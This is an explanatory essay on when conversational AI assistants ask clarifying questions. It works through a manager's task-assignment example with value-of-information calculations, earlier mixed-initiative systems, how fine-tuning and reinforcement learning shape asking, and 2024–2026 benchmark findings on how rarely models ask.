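# How conversational assistants learn, or fail to learn, to ask clarifying questions

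## What a clarifying question is and when it is worth asking

A conversational assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that replies to requests in ordinary language. People often leave out information it needs. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to divide a project among her colleagues. The fastest plan gives Ana a large task on Thursday, but the manager has not said whether Ana is free that day. The assistant can ask, or it can give the manager that plan immediately. If Ana is busy, the manager may not notice the problem until Thursday.

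A clarifying question is a question an assistant asks to get information it needs to do the task well. The manager's request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the best response depends on. Ana's availability is hidden information, a relevant fact that the assistant cannot see.

The manager may or may not have the information the assistant lacks. She may know about Thursday but not have thought to mention it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people "often leave out what seems obvious", and a manager who approved Ana's day off last week may feel that it hardly needs saying. If she doesn't know, she has to write to Ana before she can reply. The question may still be a good one, but it then takes two people's time and the answer comes later.

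### Meaning and missing facts

Some clarifying questions are about what the user's words meant, and others are about missing facts. If the manager's team has two projects running, the assistant might ask which one she means. It might instead ask whether Ana is free on Thursday because the manager didn't say, even though nothing in her request was unclear.

Researchers often reserve the word "clarification" for questions about meaning. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) defines a clarification as an attempt to disambiguate what the other person said, and a "follow-up" as a turn that builds on what was said and seeks additional information. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from the linguists Benotti and Blackburn that helps to tell the two apart by putting "O.K." in front of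 the question. "O.K. Is Ana free on Thursday?" sounds natural because the speaker has understood and wants to know more. "O.K. Which project do you mean?" sounds odd because the speaker has just claimed to understand.

The distinction is hard to draw in practice. In the 2025 study, three of the researchers labelled 30 dialogues by hand, and much of their early disagreement was over this distinction. After discussion and relabelling, they reached a kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The 2024 study used GPT-4 for the labelling. Without worked examples, the model often confused the two, and its score for spotting clarifications rose from 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1 when the prompt included examples. A study that counts only "clarifications" will miss the question about Ana, while "follow-up" in the 2025 scheme also includes things that are not questions for missing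 facts, such as a user's request to make a story longer.

### The value of a question

Whether the assistant should ask about Ana depends on what it would do with the answer. Suppose Plan A relies on Ana and is worth 10 if she is free on Thursday and 0 if she is not. Plan B does not need her and is worth 6 either way. Given what the assistant knows, the probability that Ana is free is 0.7.

If the assistant acts at once, plan A has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and plan B is worth 6, so it should choose plan A. If it asks first, it learns with probability 0.7 that Ana is free and uses plan A, which is worth 10. With probability 0.3 it learns that she is not free and uses plan B, which is worth 6. The expected value of asking first is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and the value of the question is 8.8 − 7 = 1.8.

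In general, the value of a question is the expected outcome of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected outcome of the best action now:

value(q) = Σ P(y) × [best expected outcome given answer y] − [best expected outcome now]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this formula to decide when an assistant should ask, and then subtract a cost for each question to cover the user's time and effort. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and if no question has a positive net value it acts.

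In Ana's case, all of the gain from asking comes from the three times in ten when the answer is no, because a yes leaves the manager's plan unchanged. If the probability that Ana is free were 0.98, asking would add little. Acting at once would yield 9.8 and asking first 9.92, a gain of 0.12. A question whose answer could not change the plan has no value, even if it sounds relevant.

The question about Ana is worth the most, 2.4, at a probability of 0.6, because the two plans tie there and the assistant has no reason to prefer either without asking. At 0.5, where the assistant is most uncertain about the fact, the question is worth 2.

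Now suppose that the manager's effort in answering counts as 0.5 on the same scale. At a probability of 0.7, the question is still worth asking, because its value exceeds that effort by 1.3. At 0.98, the assistant would be over-asking, which means asking a question whose value is less than the effort of answering it. Telling a model to ask is not enough to make it ask well. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

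The arithmetic above assumes that the manager's answer is correct, but she could be wrong. Suppose she answers from memory and is right nine times in ten, whichever answer is true. The assistant should still follow her answer, but the expected outcome after asking drops from 8.8 to 8.34, and the value of the question drops from 1.8 to 1.34. If she knows no more than the assistant and does not check with Ana, the value is zero.

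The 1.8 can also be calculated as expected regret, the measure used in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026). Expected regret is how much someone stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. If the assistant chooses plan A and Ana is away, it gets 0 instead of the 6 that plan B would have given. That regret of 6 has probability 0.3, so the expected regret is 1.8. When the answer would remove all uncertainty, expected regret equals the value of the question.

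A rule that asks whenever confidence falls below some threshold is simpler, but it ignores the stakes. If every outcome in Ana's case were multiplied by ten, the question would be worth 18 rather than 1.8, but the probability that she is free would still be 0.7. To test this point, Dong and colleagues used a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and a diagnosis task in which naming the right disease earned 10. Their method had the language model state probabilities for the possible goals, predict how the user would answer each candidate question, and restate the probabilities after each predicted answer. Across their tasks, which also included flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

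Those tasks came with the points already assigned, but with a manager's request, a person or a system has to estimate how bad an empty desk on Thursday would be. The model's probabilities may also be inaccurate. If a model puts Ana's chance of being free at 0.98 when the evidence supports 0.7, it will follow the rule correctly, compute a value of 0.12, and skip the question.

### Other ways to reply

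An assistant can respond to an underspecified request by asking a clarifying question, guessing silently, stating an assumption and proceeding, covering every case, or declining. Studies classify these responses differently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long research tasks, sorts replies into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of recognising that information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, counts both a clarifying question and an answer with several perspectives as proper "abstention" on an underspecified request, so a model can score high without asking anything.

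If the assistant guesses silently, the manager gets plan A, with an expected value of 7 and no effort on her part. But the plan fails three times in ten, and the assistant hasn't warned her that it depends on Ana.

When the assistant states an assumption, it produces plan A and adds that it assumed Ana is free on Thursday. If the assumption is wrong and the manager notices and corrects it, she gets plan B, but having to revise lowers its value to her by r. The expected value is 8.8 − 0.3r, because she revises only when the assumption is wrong, whereas she would have to answer a question every time. So a stated assumption is better than a question when 0.3r is less than the value lost by asking. If revising loses 1 and asking loses 0.5, the expected value is 8.5 with a stated assumption and 8.3 with a question.

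This is roughly OpenAI's written policy for its models. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such published rules, reproduces a version of the rule on clarifying questions. According to that version, trivial questions may waste the user's time and "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". The assistant should typically attempt the request and mention what further information would help, unless the request is too unclear or a wrong assumption would do too much harm.

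But the calculation depends on the manager reading the assumption. If she notices it only half the time, the expected outcome falls to 7.75, below the 8.3 from asking. She must also know whether the assumption is true, or at least think to check.

The manager must also be able to correct a stated assumption in time. If the assistant has access to the team's calendar and email, it might send out the assignments as soon as it has drawn them up, and colleagues might start work or book travel before she reads that the plan assumed Ana was free. The plan would then be hard to change, and stating the assumption would have helped no more than guessing silently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It calls for extra care with actions that may be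 difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

People seem to make a similar adjustment, though a rough one. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, 120 participants read scenarios in which someone told them to do something, and rated how likely they were to respond in various ways. The possible mistake was either minor (opening the wrong kitchen cabinet) or serious (taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door). Participants leaned more towards asking when the mistake was serious, but only by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Uncertainty about the target had a much larger effect, raising the rating for asking by about 20 points. Going from two possible targets to three didn't raise it further, although the expected regret of a guess does rise. The situations were imagined, so the effect sizes deserve some caution. Still, the pattern fits a rule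 of thumb, "if unsure, ask", as well as it fits a calculation of expected regret.

To cover every case, the assistant gives the manager both plans and tells her which to use if Ana is free and which to use if she isn't. This is an excellent reply when only one yes-or-no fact is missing, because the manager gets the full 8.8, less the effort of reading two plans. But the number of cases doubles with each additional unknown, so if the availability of four colleagues is in doubt, there are sixteen combinations.

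Another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues shows people making this trade. Participants played, for instance, a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, split between two categories such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer either almost certainly preferred one category or was equally likely to want either. Compared with when they had a clue to the customer's preference, participants without one listed everything more often if there were four drinks, but asked no more questions. If there were eight drinks, they asked more. The guidelines in *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations in which models answer from retrieved documents, follow the same logic. They call for a short answer on each option when there are two or three, a bare list when there are four to eight, and an open question when there are too many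 to list. Each reply ends by asking the user which one she meant.

The assistant can also decline and tell the manager that it cannot meet the request as it stands. This is worth 0 unless she can get a plan elsewhere. Declining makes sense when every available action risks real harm and nobody can supply the missing fact, which is not the case for a project plan.

The table compares the options for Ana's case, with a penalty of 0.5 for a question and 1 for a revision, assuming that the manager answers correctly and reads any stated assumption.

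| Reply | The plan is a draft she can change | The assistant sends out the tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 7 | 7 |
| State the assumption and proceed | 8.5 | 7 |
| Ask first | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Cover both cases | 8.8, less the effort of reading two plans | not possible |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

### Horvitz and dialogue under uncertainty

The idea of estimating what information is worth before gathering it is older than conversational software. Dong and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues both take it from the statistical decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), who used it to judge whether an experiment is worth running before a decision. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied it to when software should interrupt its user.

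*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program may take the next step.) When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails to estimate the probability that she would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her whether she wanted help, or fill in an appointment without asking.

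Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of each option is a straight line, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current probability. Acting is the best option when the user wants the service and the worst when she does not. Asking is typically a little worse than acting when she wants it and much better when she does not. The lines therefore cross at two thresholds, and the program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one.

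The same reasoning applies to Ana's case if we treat plan B as the cautious choice. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking a question, the assistant should use plan B without asking when the probability that Ana is free is below 0.125, use plan A without asking when it is above about 0.92, and ask anywhere in between. It should therefore ask at a probability of 0.7 but use plan A without asking at 0.98.

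The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on another task, so the program should have more confidence before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers the confidence needed to act. LookOut users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

One of the paper's design principles is that doing less, but correctly, can be better than making a precise mistake. When LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing, and left the rest to the user. This suggests another reply to the manager: the assistant could assign everything that does not depend on Ana and leave Thursday's task open.

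LookOut, however, relied on its designers or the user to supply the utility of asking, and its question was always much the same. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) went further with the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype that handled spoken front-desk requests. For each thing it might find out, the program calculated the expected utility of the best decision given each possible answer, then added these utilities up, weighted by how probable the answers were. If this analysis picked out the word "shuttle", the program could ask whether the request was about getting a shuttle. Since such a question can be out of place, Paek and Horvitz gave it a penalty that varied with the context, and the program also kept count of the questions it had already asked.

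*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000), their later paper, compares the burden of asking now with the burden of clearing up a misunderstanding later. Its list of strategies includes "declare intention before action", which is close to stating an assumption. It also explains a shortcut that Dong and colleagues still use a version of. Programs usually estimate the value of only the next question, because an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions. This can undervalue questions that are useful only together. For example, if a plan needs both Ana and a meeting room, finding out whether one of them is available may not change the plan, while finding out about both would.

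The 2000 paper supports its design with sample interactions rather than a user trial, and the authors built the first versions of their probability models by hand for a narrow set of tasks. A language model can receive any request, and nobody has written out its options and their utilities. Su and Cardie (2026) also found, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, that models often identify ambiguity when told to judge it but still answer directly. Unless developers add a procedure like that of Dong and colleagues, an assistant's training determines whether it asks about Ana.

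### How developers train an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet an assistant. Given the manager's request, it might continue with a plan, a question, or three more similar requests, since all of these occur in the text people write.

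Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a pretrained model behave like an assistant by training it on example conversations, so that it becomes more likely to produce the replies they contain. This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did in the same context. If the demonstrator answered the manager's request with plan A, training makes plan A more likely, regardless of what happened on Thursday. Sometimes the demonstrator had seen Ana's calendar and the model has not. A demonstrator who knows facts that the learner cannot see is called a privileged demonstrator.

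Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples to copy. A person or another model judges which of two replies to the same request is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on these pairs, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Another common method first trains a separate model to predict the judgements, then trains the assistant to write replies that this model rates highly. Both methods depend heavily on what the judge could see. A judge shown only the assistant's next message has to rate a question about Ana before anyone has answered it.

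In reinforcement learning (RL), the model takes actions and receives a reward based on their results. Suppose the reward for the manager's request is how much the plan turns out to be worth after Thursday. Over many attempts, going straight to plan A earns an average of 7, and asking first earns 8.8 before subtracting any penalty for the question. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned more, so it can learn to ask without being shown an example, as long as it sometimes tries asking during training and someone answers.

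Real managers will not answer thousands of practice questions, so researchers use a user simulator, a model that plays the user, holds hidden information and answers the assistant's questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions during simulated retail tasks, where the simulator held the customer's true goal. Their simulator revealed details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. They explain that with a more forthcoming simulator, the model tends to collect its reward without learning to ask anything useful. For example, if a simulated manager mentioned Ana's day off whenever the assistant asked if there was anything else it should know, the assistant would learn to ask that question every time.

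## How often assistants ask, and whether they notice what is missing

When an assistant gives the manager plan A without mentioning Ana's Thursday, it may have missed that her availability matters. Or it may be able to point out the gap if someone asks, but answer anyway. An assistant can also ask a bad question, one that is too vague to bring out the missing fact or whose answer hardly matters. These failures need different remedies, since rewarding an assistant for asking won't help much if it can't tell which requests have something missing.

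Tests from 2026 found all three failures and showed that models seldom ask unless something prompts them to. Whether models notice what is missing is less settled.

### Calling a question ambiguous and answering it anyway

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 short factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, which labels 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Each model had to answer the questions and, in a separate task, say whether each one was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then marked any answers that contained a clarifying question. The table gives the results for six of the models.

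| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification when told to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

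Seven of the ten models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4%) than when it was ambiguous.

Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but don't show it. This is hard to accept in full because the models also label clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 called most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it said the same of half the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label to both kinds at nearly the same rate, so its judgments carry almost no information. Across all ten models, the two rates differ by at most 25 percentage points.

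The prompt also listed ways a question can be ambiguous, so the model did not have to raise the issue itself. A model asked whether anything is missing from the manager's request might well name Ana's availability, along with the budget, the deadline and everyone else's holidays. It might still fail to notice, while drawing up a plan, that the plan depends on her.

Some of the "clear" questions may be clear only to a reader who has the Wikipedia passages that come with them. When Su and Cardie supplied those passages, GPT-4o wrongly called 36% of the clear questions ambiguous, down from 62%. But it also caught fewer of the ambiguous ones, 62% instead of 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, whatever the passages contain. If the same holds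 for missing facts, giving an assistant the manager's project folder could make it less likely to ask about Ana, even if the folder contains nothing about Thursday.

The low rates of asking also need careful interpretation, because the instructions told the models to answer. The scheme for sorting replies has no category for those that cover every case, so a reply that lists all the actresses who played Annie counts as an answer, just like a guess that doesn't mention the ambiguity. The labels are also somewhat noisy. GPT-5 nano labelled none of GPT-4.1's replies to the clear questions as refusals or questions, but it classed about 6% of them as something else other than a plain answer. Even if every reply to an ambiguous question that was classed this way contained a request for clarification, GPT-4.1 would have asked about 8% of the time.

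### Gaps in longer tasks

Su and Cardie tested only questions about meaning, on models that were no longer new in 2026. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* uses a newer model, GPT-5.4, and research queries with whole pieces of information removed. Its evidence of what people omit in practice comes from three junior researchers, who used a research agent for two weeks and rephrased any query that got an unsatisfactory answer. This produced 203 pairs of first and last attempts. In 176 pairs, the last attempt contained something the first had lacked. Most often this was the scope of the question, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by precise terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

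The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks and gave the shortened queries to three agents: GPT-5.4 with search tools, and DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for this kind of work. When all the removable information was gone, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller models in at most 2%. When only the scope was removed, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of runs. In most conditions, agents stated an assumption more often than they asked. But by far the most common outcome was a report with no sign, in the reasoning or the answer, that anything was missing. This happened in 48% to 93% of runs when all the removable information was gone.

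The reports still cited their sources about as accurately as before, but they answered the wrong question more often. With all the removable information taken out of the query, scores measured against the original query fell by 26% to 65%. One original query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the query no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

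But nobody could tell from the shortened query that a tonsillectomy was missing, because it still reads as a reasonable question about a broader subject. Some of the "unaware" runs therefore had nothing to notice, and part of the fall in scores comes from grading answers to the broader question against the original one. A query that is visibly incomplete is a better test. Another query asked about trapping nets in a named species of fungus, and when the researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu's answer specified which kinds of fungi it took the question to mean.

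In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no sign of noticing the missing information. The researchers suggest that agents tend to notice it when the query is especially unclear, which would make those runs harder to begin with. There was also no user to correct a wrong assumption. Asking may also have been pointless for DR Tulu, whose public demo takes no follow-up messages.

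In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask about information missing from their tasks. They deleted one or two pieces of information from office, programming and tool-use tasks that agents could otherwise do or make good progress on. They then ran agents on each candidate to see whether the deletion mattered, and discarded those where it had merely produced a different task, which left 285 variants. For example, deleting the age range from "Find me all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "Find me all users", which is still a complete request. Agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, who answered only questions about the deleted information and otherwise told them to use their judgement.

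On the tool-use tasks with two pieces deleted, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 38.7% of tasks without the tool and 80.6% with it. GPT-5.2 went from 40.3% to 77.4%. With one piece deleted, the five models tested gained between 10.6 and 31.6 points. So frontier models can find and fill many gaps when they have the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply don't notice them. But having the tool is itself a hint, and even with it, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 stayed well below the 100% they reached on the complete tasks.

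How the information goes missing also seems to matter. When Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different ways of removing it, vague wording such as "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the information outright sometimes left a gap the agent could recognise. If the manager asks for a plan "around the usual constraints", the phrase makes it seem that Thursday is taken care of. *CLAIM* (2026), in its review of earlier benchmarks, describes a related weakness: models that can solve a complete problem often cannot work out which fact is missing from an incomplete one.

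### Comparing assistants with people

Whether an assistant asks too little depends partly on how much a person would ask in its place. The 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues compared about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection in which people talk to OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat with 490 from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant for another. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose of each turn.

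Its best-known finding is that language models were "three times less likely to initiate clarification" than humans. The humans in that comparison are the users. They asked what the assistant had meant in 6% of their turns, while the assistants asked what the user had meant in 2% of theirs. Someone who has just received a long reply on an unfamiliar subject has more to ask about than the author of the reply does. A fairer comparison is with the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ, and they clarified in about 2% of their turns as well. On questions about meaning, then, these logs do not show language models asking less than human assistants. (The labels are rough at this level anyway. In the check against human annotators, the test set contained only seven clarifications, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 out of 1 on them.)

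The difference is much larger for follow-ups, the category that would include the question about Ana. Users of WildChat and Bing Chat produced 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, while users in MultiWOZ produced only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Some of this difference must come from the users, whose follow-ups include requests as well as questions, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to users alone.

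The models wrote more instead of asking. Shaikh and colleagues classed 45% of the models' turns as giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns. Giving more can be a way to cover every case, but users of the two AI services still corrected the assistant or restated their request in roughly 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, the chance of such a correction was 12% at the start and 30% immediately after another. A question would have prevented some of these corrections, though others presumably followed plain mistakes.

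The 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues comes closer to comparing humans and a model under the same conditions. The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the conversation up to that point. In the support conversations, 27.9% of the human messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of the model's. For fundraising, the figures were 8.2% and 1.7%. In the lessons they were almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.6%, but the model asked at different moments. Questions about meaning made up at most 3.8% of the human messages and almost none of the model's.

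GPT-4 did little better on the support conversations, asking follow-up questions in 12.3% of its messages. Both models are old, however, and a supporter who asks "Are you happy about the new position?" is partly keeping the conversation going. A manager waiting for a plan may have less patience for such questions.

The 2025 study also produced a benchmark, RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. The researchers trained a model to predict, from a user's first message alone, whether the next one would correct the assistant, clarify something, follow up or do none of these. They kept messages where the prediction was confident and right. If the user's next message did any of the first three, the benchmark counted the first message as one where the assistant should have asked a question. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average. They asked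 the right kind of question in 2% of the cases that called for one, and correctly asked nothing in 96% of the cases that did not. A program that never asked anything would have scored 24%, because 139 of the 578 messages in the test set called for no question.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since all seven models have had successors. The labels are also weak. The prediction model had an AUC of only 0.61, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only the correct predictions helps, but a user's second message is poor evidence that the assistant should have asked a question. RIFTS counts a clarifying question as the correct response to "Blackburn rovers vs West Bromwich albion prediction", although an assistant with web search could look up both teams and answer.

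### Whether telling a model to ask is enough

If models can ask but don't, the obvious remedy is to tell them to. In the 2024 study, Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to use follow-up questions. In the support conversations, follow-ups rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%.

The timing of the questions improved less than their number. Agreement with the human supporters on when to follow up rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26. That is still poor, but two people doing the same task reached only 0.36, so human timing is a weak standard to judge by. The prompt raised the rate of questions about meaning from zero to 1.2%, and agreement on when to ask them was slightly worse than chance.

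*How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people replying to posts on a Reddit forum for everyday questions. A prompt that encouraged questions when needed raised requests for information up to 85.1 percentage points above the human level. Two other prompts, one listing the kinds of question people ask and one telling the model to imitate Reddit users, did not consistently bring the models closer to the human mix of questions either. Matching forum users may not be the right goal for an assistant, but the models' questions had a clearer problem. They often followed a template, such as "Would you like to know more about…?", and came at the end of a long reply, too late for the user's answer to improve it.

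In 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether a model asks for clarification when it needs to. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, 1,952 questions about financial tables, of which about 16% were ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question asked for an amount without naming the year when the table listed two. When the prompt simply told the model to answer, it never asked for clarification and scored 0.312 out of 1 for its answers. When the prompt told it to ask first, it always did, and its score fell to 0.177. When the prompt left the choice to the model, its score rose to 0.481, but the model asked about clear questions more often (41.0%) than ambiguous ones (32.9%).

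An instruction to ask a question works better when a separate model decides when to give it. In the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues used a prediction model to add the instruction only where it predicted trouble. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% on RIFTS with this method, against 27% for the best model without it. The comparison favors the method, because a prediction model built in the same way had chosen the test messages. But the result suggests that the small model could already write a suitable question and could not tell when to ask it.

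Among newer models, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little, although all had the same tool. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results on software tasks often level off or decline as the number of questions grows. GPT-5 averaged 5.1 questions per task, and a model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer did as well with 3.0.

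The manager's case shows how much the timing of questions matters. Suppose she makes 100 requests. In 16 of them, the chance that Ana is free is 0.7, and a question brings a net gain of 1.3. In the other 84, the chance is 0.98, and a question loses 0.38. Compared with an assistant that never asked, one that asked only in the 16 cases would gain 20.8, and one that always asked would lose 11.1. An assistant that asked at the rates Li and colleagues measured when the model could choose would lose about 6. Even one that asked whenever it judged a request ambiguous, with GPT-4.1's rates from Su and Cardie's test, would lose about 1.

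## What a model learns when questions are rare in its training conversations

Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of training that shows a model how an assistant replies. If the example conversations rarely contain clarifying questions, the model tends to ask few too, but the overall share of questions matters less than how often the assistant in the examples responds to an incomplete request with a question.

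### What the training rewards

In SFT, the developer gives the model a request x and a demonstrated reply, which is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The developer then adjusts the model to reduce a loss. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the standard one:

loss = average over the examples of [ − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here P is the probability the model gives to the token the demonstrator wrote next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. The losses for all the tokens in a reply add up to minus the log of the probability of the whole reply, so training reduces the loss by making the demonstrated replies more probable.

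The formula doesn't measure how good a reply is, so a question gets no credit even if it would have served the manager better than the demonstrated plan. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that this loss counts only the replies in the data and ignores other plausible ones.

When demonstrators reply to similar requests in different ways, the model has to divide its probability between them. Suppose the data contain 1,000 replies to requests to allocate tasks, that 30 of these replies are clarifying questions, and that nothing in the context distinguishes those 30 requests from the rest. Let a be the share of questions in the data (0.03) and b the probability that the model replies with a question. The part of the loss that depends on b is

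−a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b)

and it is lowest when b = a. The best-fitting model therefore asks 3% of the time, with a loss of 0.135. A model that asked half the time would have a loss of 0.693. One that asked once in a thousand replies would have a loss of 0.208, so training also penalises a model for asking less often than the demonstrators did. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, call SFT "mode-covering" for this reason: the model has to leave some probability for everything the demonstrators did, including what they did rarely.

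The 0.135 that remains is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the demonstrators' choices are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the SFT loss equals this entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those frequencies.

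How often the manager sees a question also depends on how the assistant picks its reply. She gets a question 3% of the time if it samples according to its probabilities, and never if it always picks the likelier kind of reply. Many systems lower the sampling "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier. If a reply can open in only two ways, one leading to a question and the other to a plan, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the 3% to about 0.1%.

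Counts of clarifying questions also depend on how many replies are sampled per prompt. *Generation Space Size* (2025) reports an experiment that drew ten replies to each of 871 prompts and counted the prompts for which at least one reply contained a clarifying question. There were 124 such prompts (14%) for Llama-8B-Instruct and 382 (44%) for Qwen3-8B. If each model were equally likely to ask on every prompt, these counts would correspond to questions in only 1.5% and 5.6% of individual replies. The real chance surely varies from prompt to prompt, but a user who gets one reply will see questions far less often than 14% or 44% of the time.

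### Where the questions occur

Now suppose that 60 of the 1,000 requests are recognisably incomplete, like the manager's, and that all 30 questions are replies to these. The best-fitting model asks a question in half of the 60 cases and in none of the other 940. Its loss falls from 0.135 to 0.042, so training rewards the model for learning to recognise the incomplete requests, provided it can distinguish them from the others.

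The data contain 30 questions either way, but the two models differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose that a question brings the user a net gain of 1.3 in each of the 60 incomplete requests, as it does in the manager's, and a net loss of only 0.5 in each of the other 940. Compared with never asking, the model that asks in half of the incomplete cases gains 39. The model that asks at random 3% of the time asks about 2 useful questions and 28 useless ones, and loses about 12.

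A high overall rate of questions can also be misleading. If 100 of the 1,000 replies contained a question, but every question was an offer such as "Would you like this as a table?" after a complete request, the model would often ask questions but would not ask about Ana.

If an assistant always gives the likelier kind of reply, a small difference in how often demonstrators asked questions can greatly change how often it asks them. It would ask in all 60 incomplete cases if demonstrators asked in 31 of them, but in none if they asked in 29.

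Real training only approximates the best-fitting model, but an experiment in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) suggests that models do learn this kind of pattern. The experiment used Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had already been instruction-tuned and at the start almost always answered directly. Both were then fine-tuned on PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about financial data in which some of the user's turns are ambiguous and the assistant asks about them. After this supervised fine-tuning, Llama asked on 68% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen on 71%. Their accuracy on clear turns, where the right choice was to answer, fell by only one and two percentage points, respectively.

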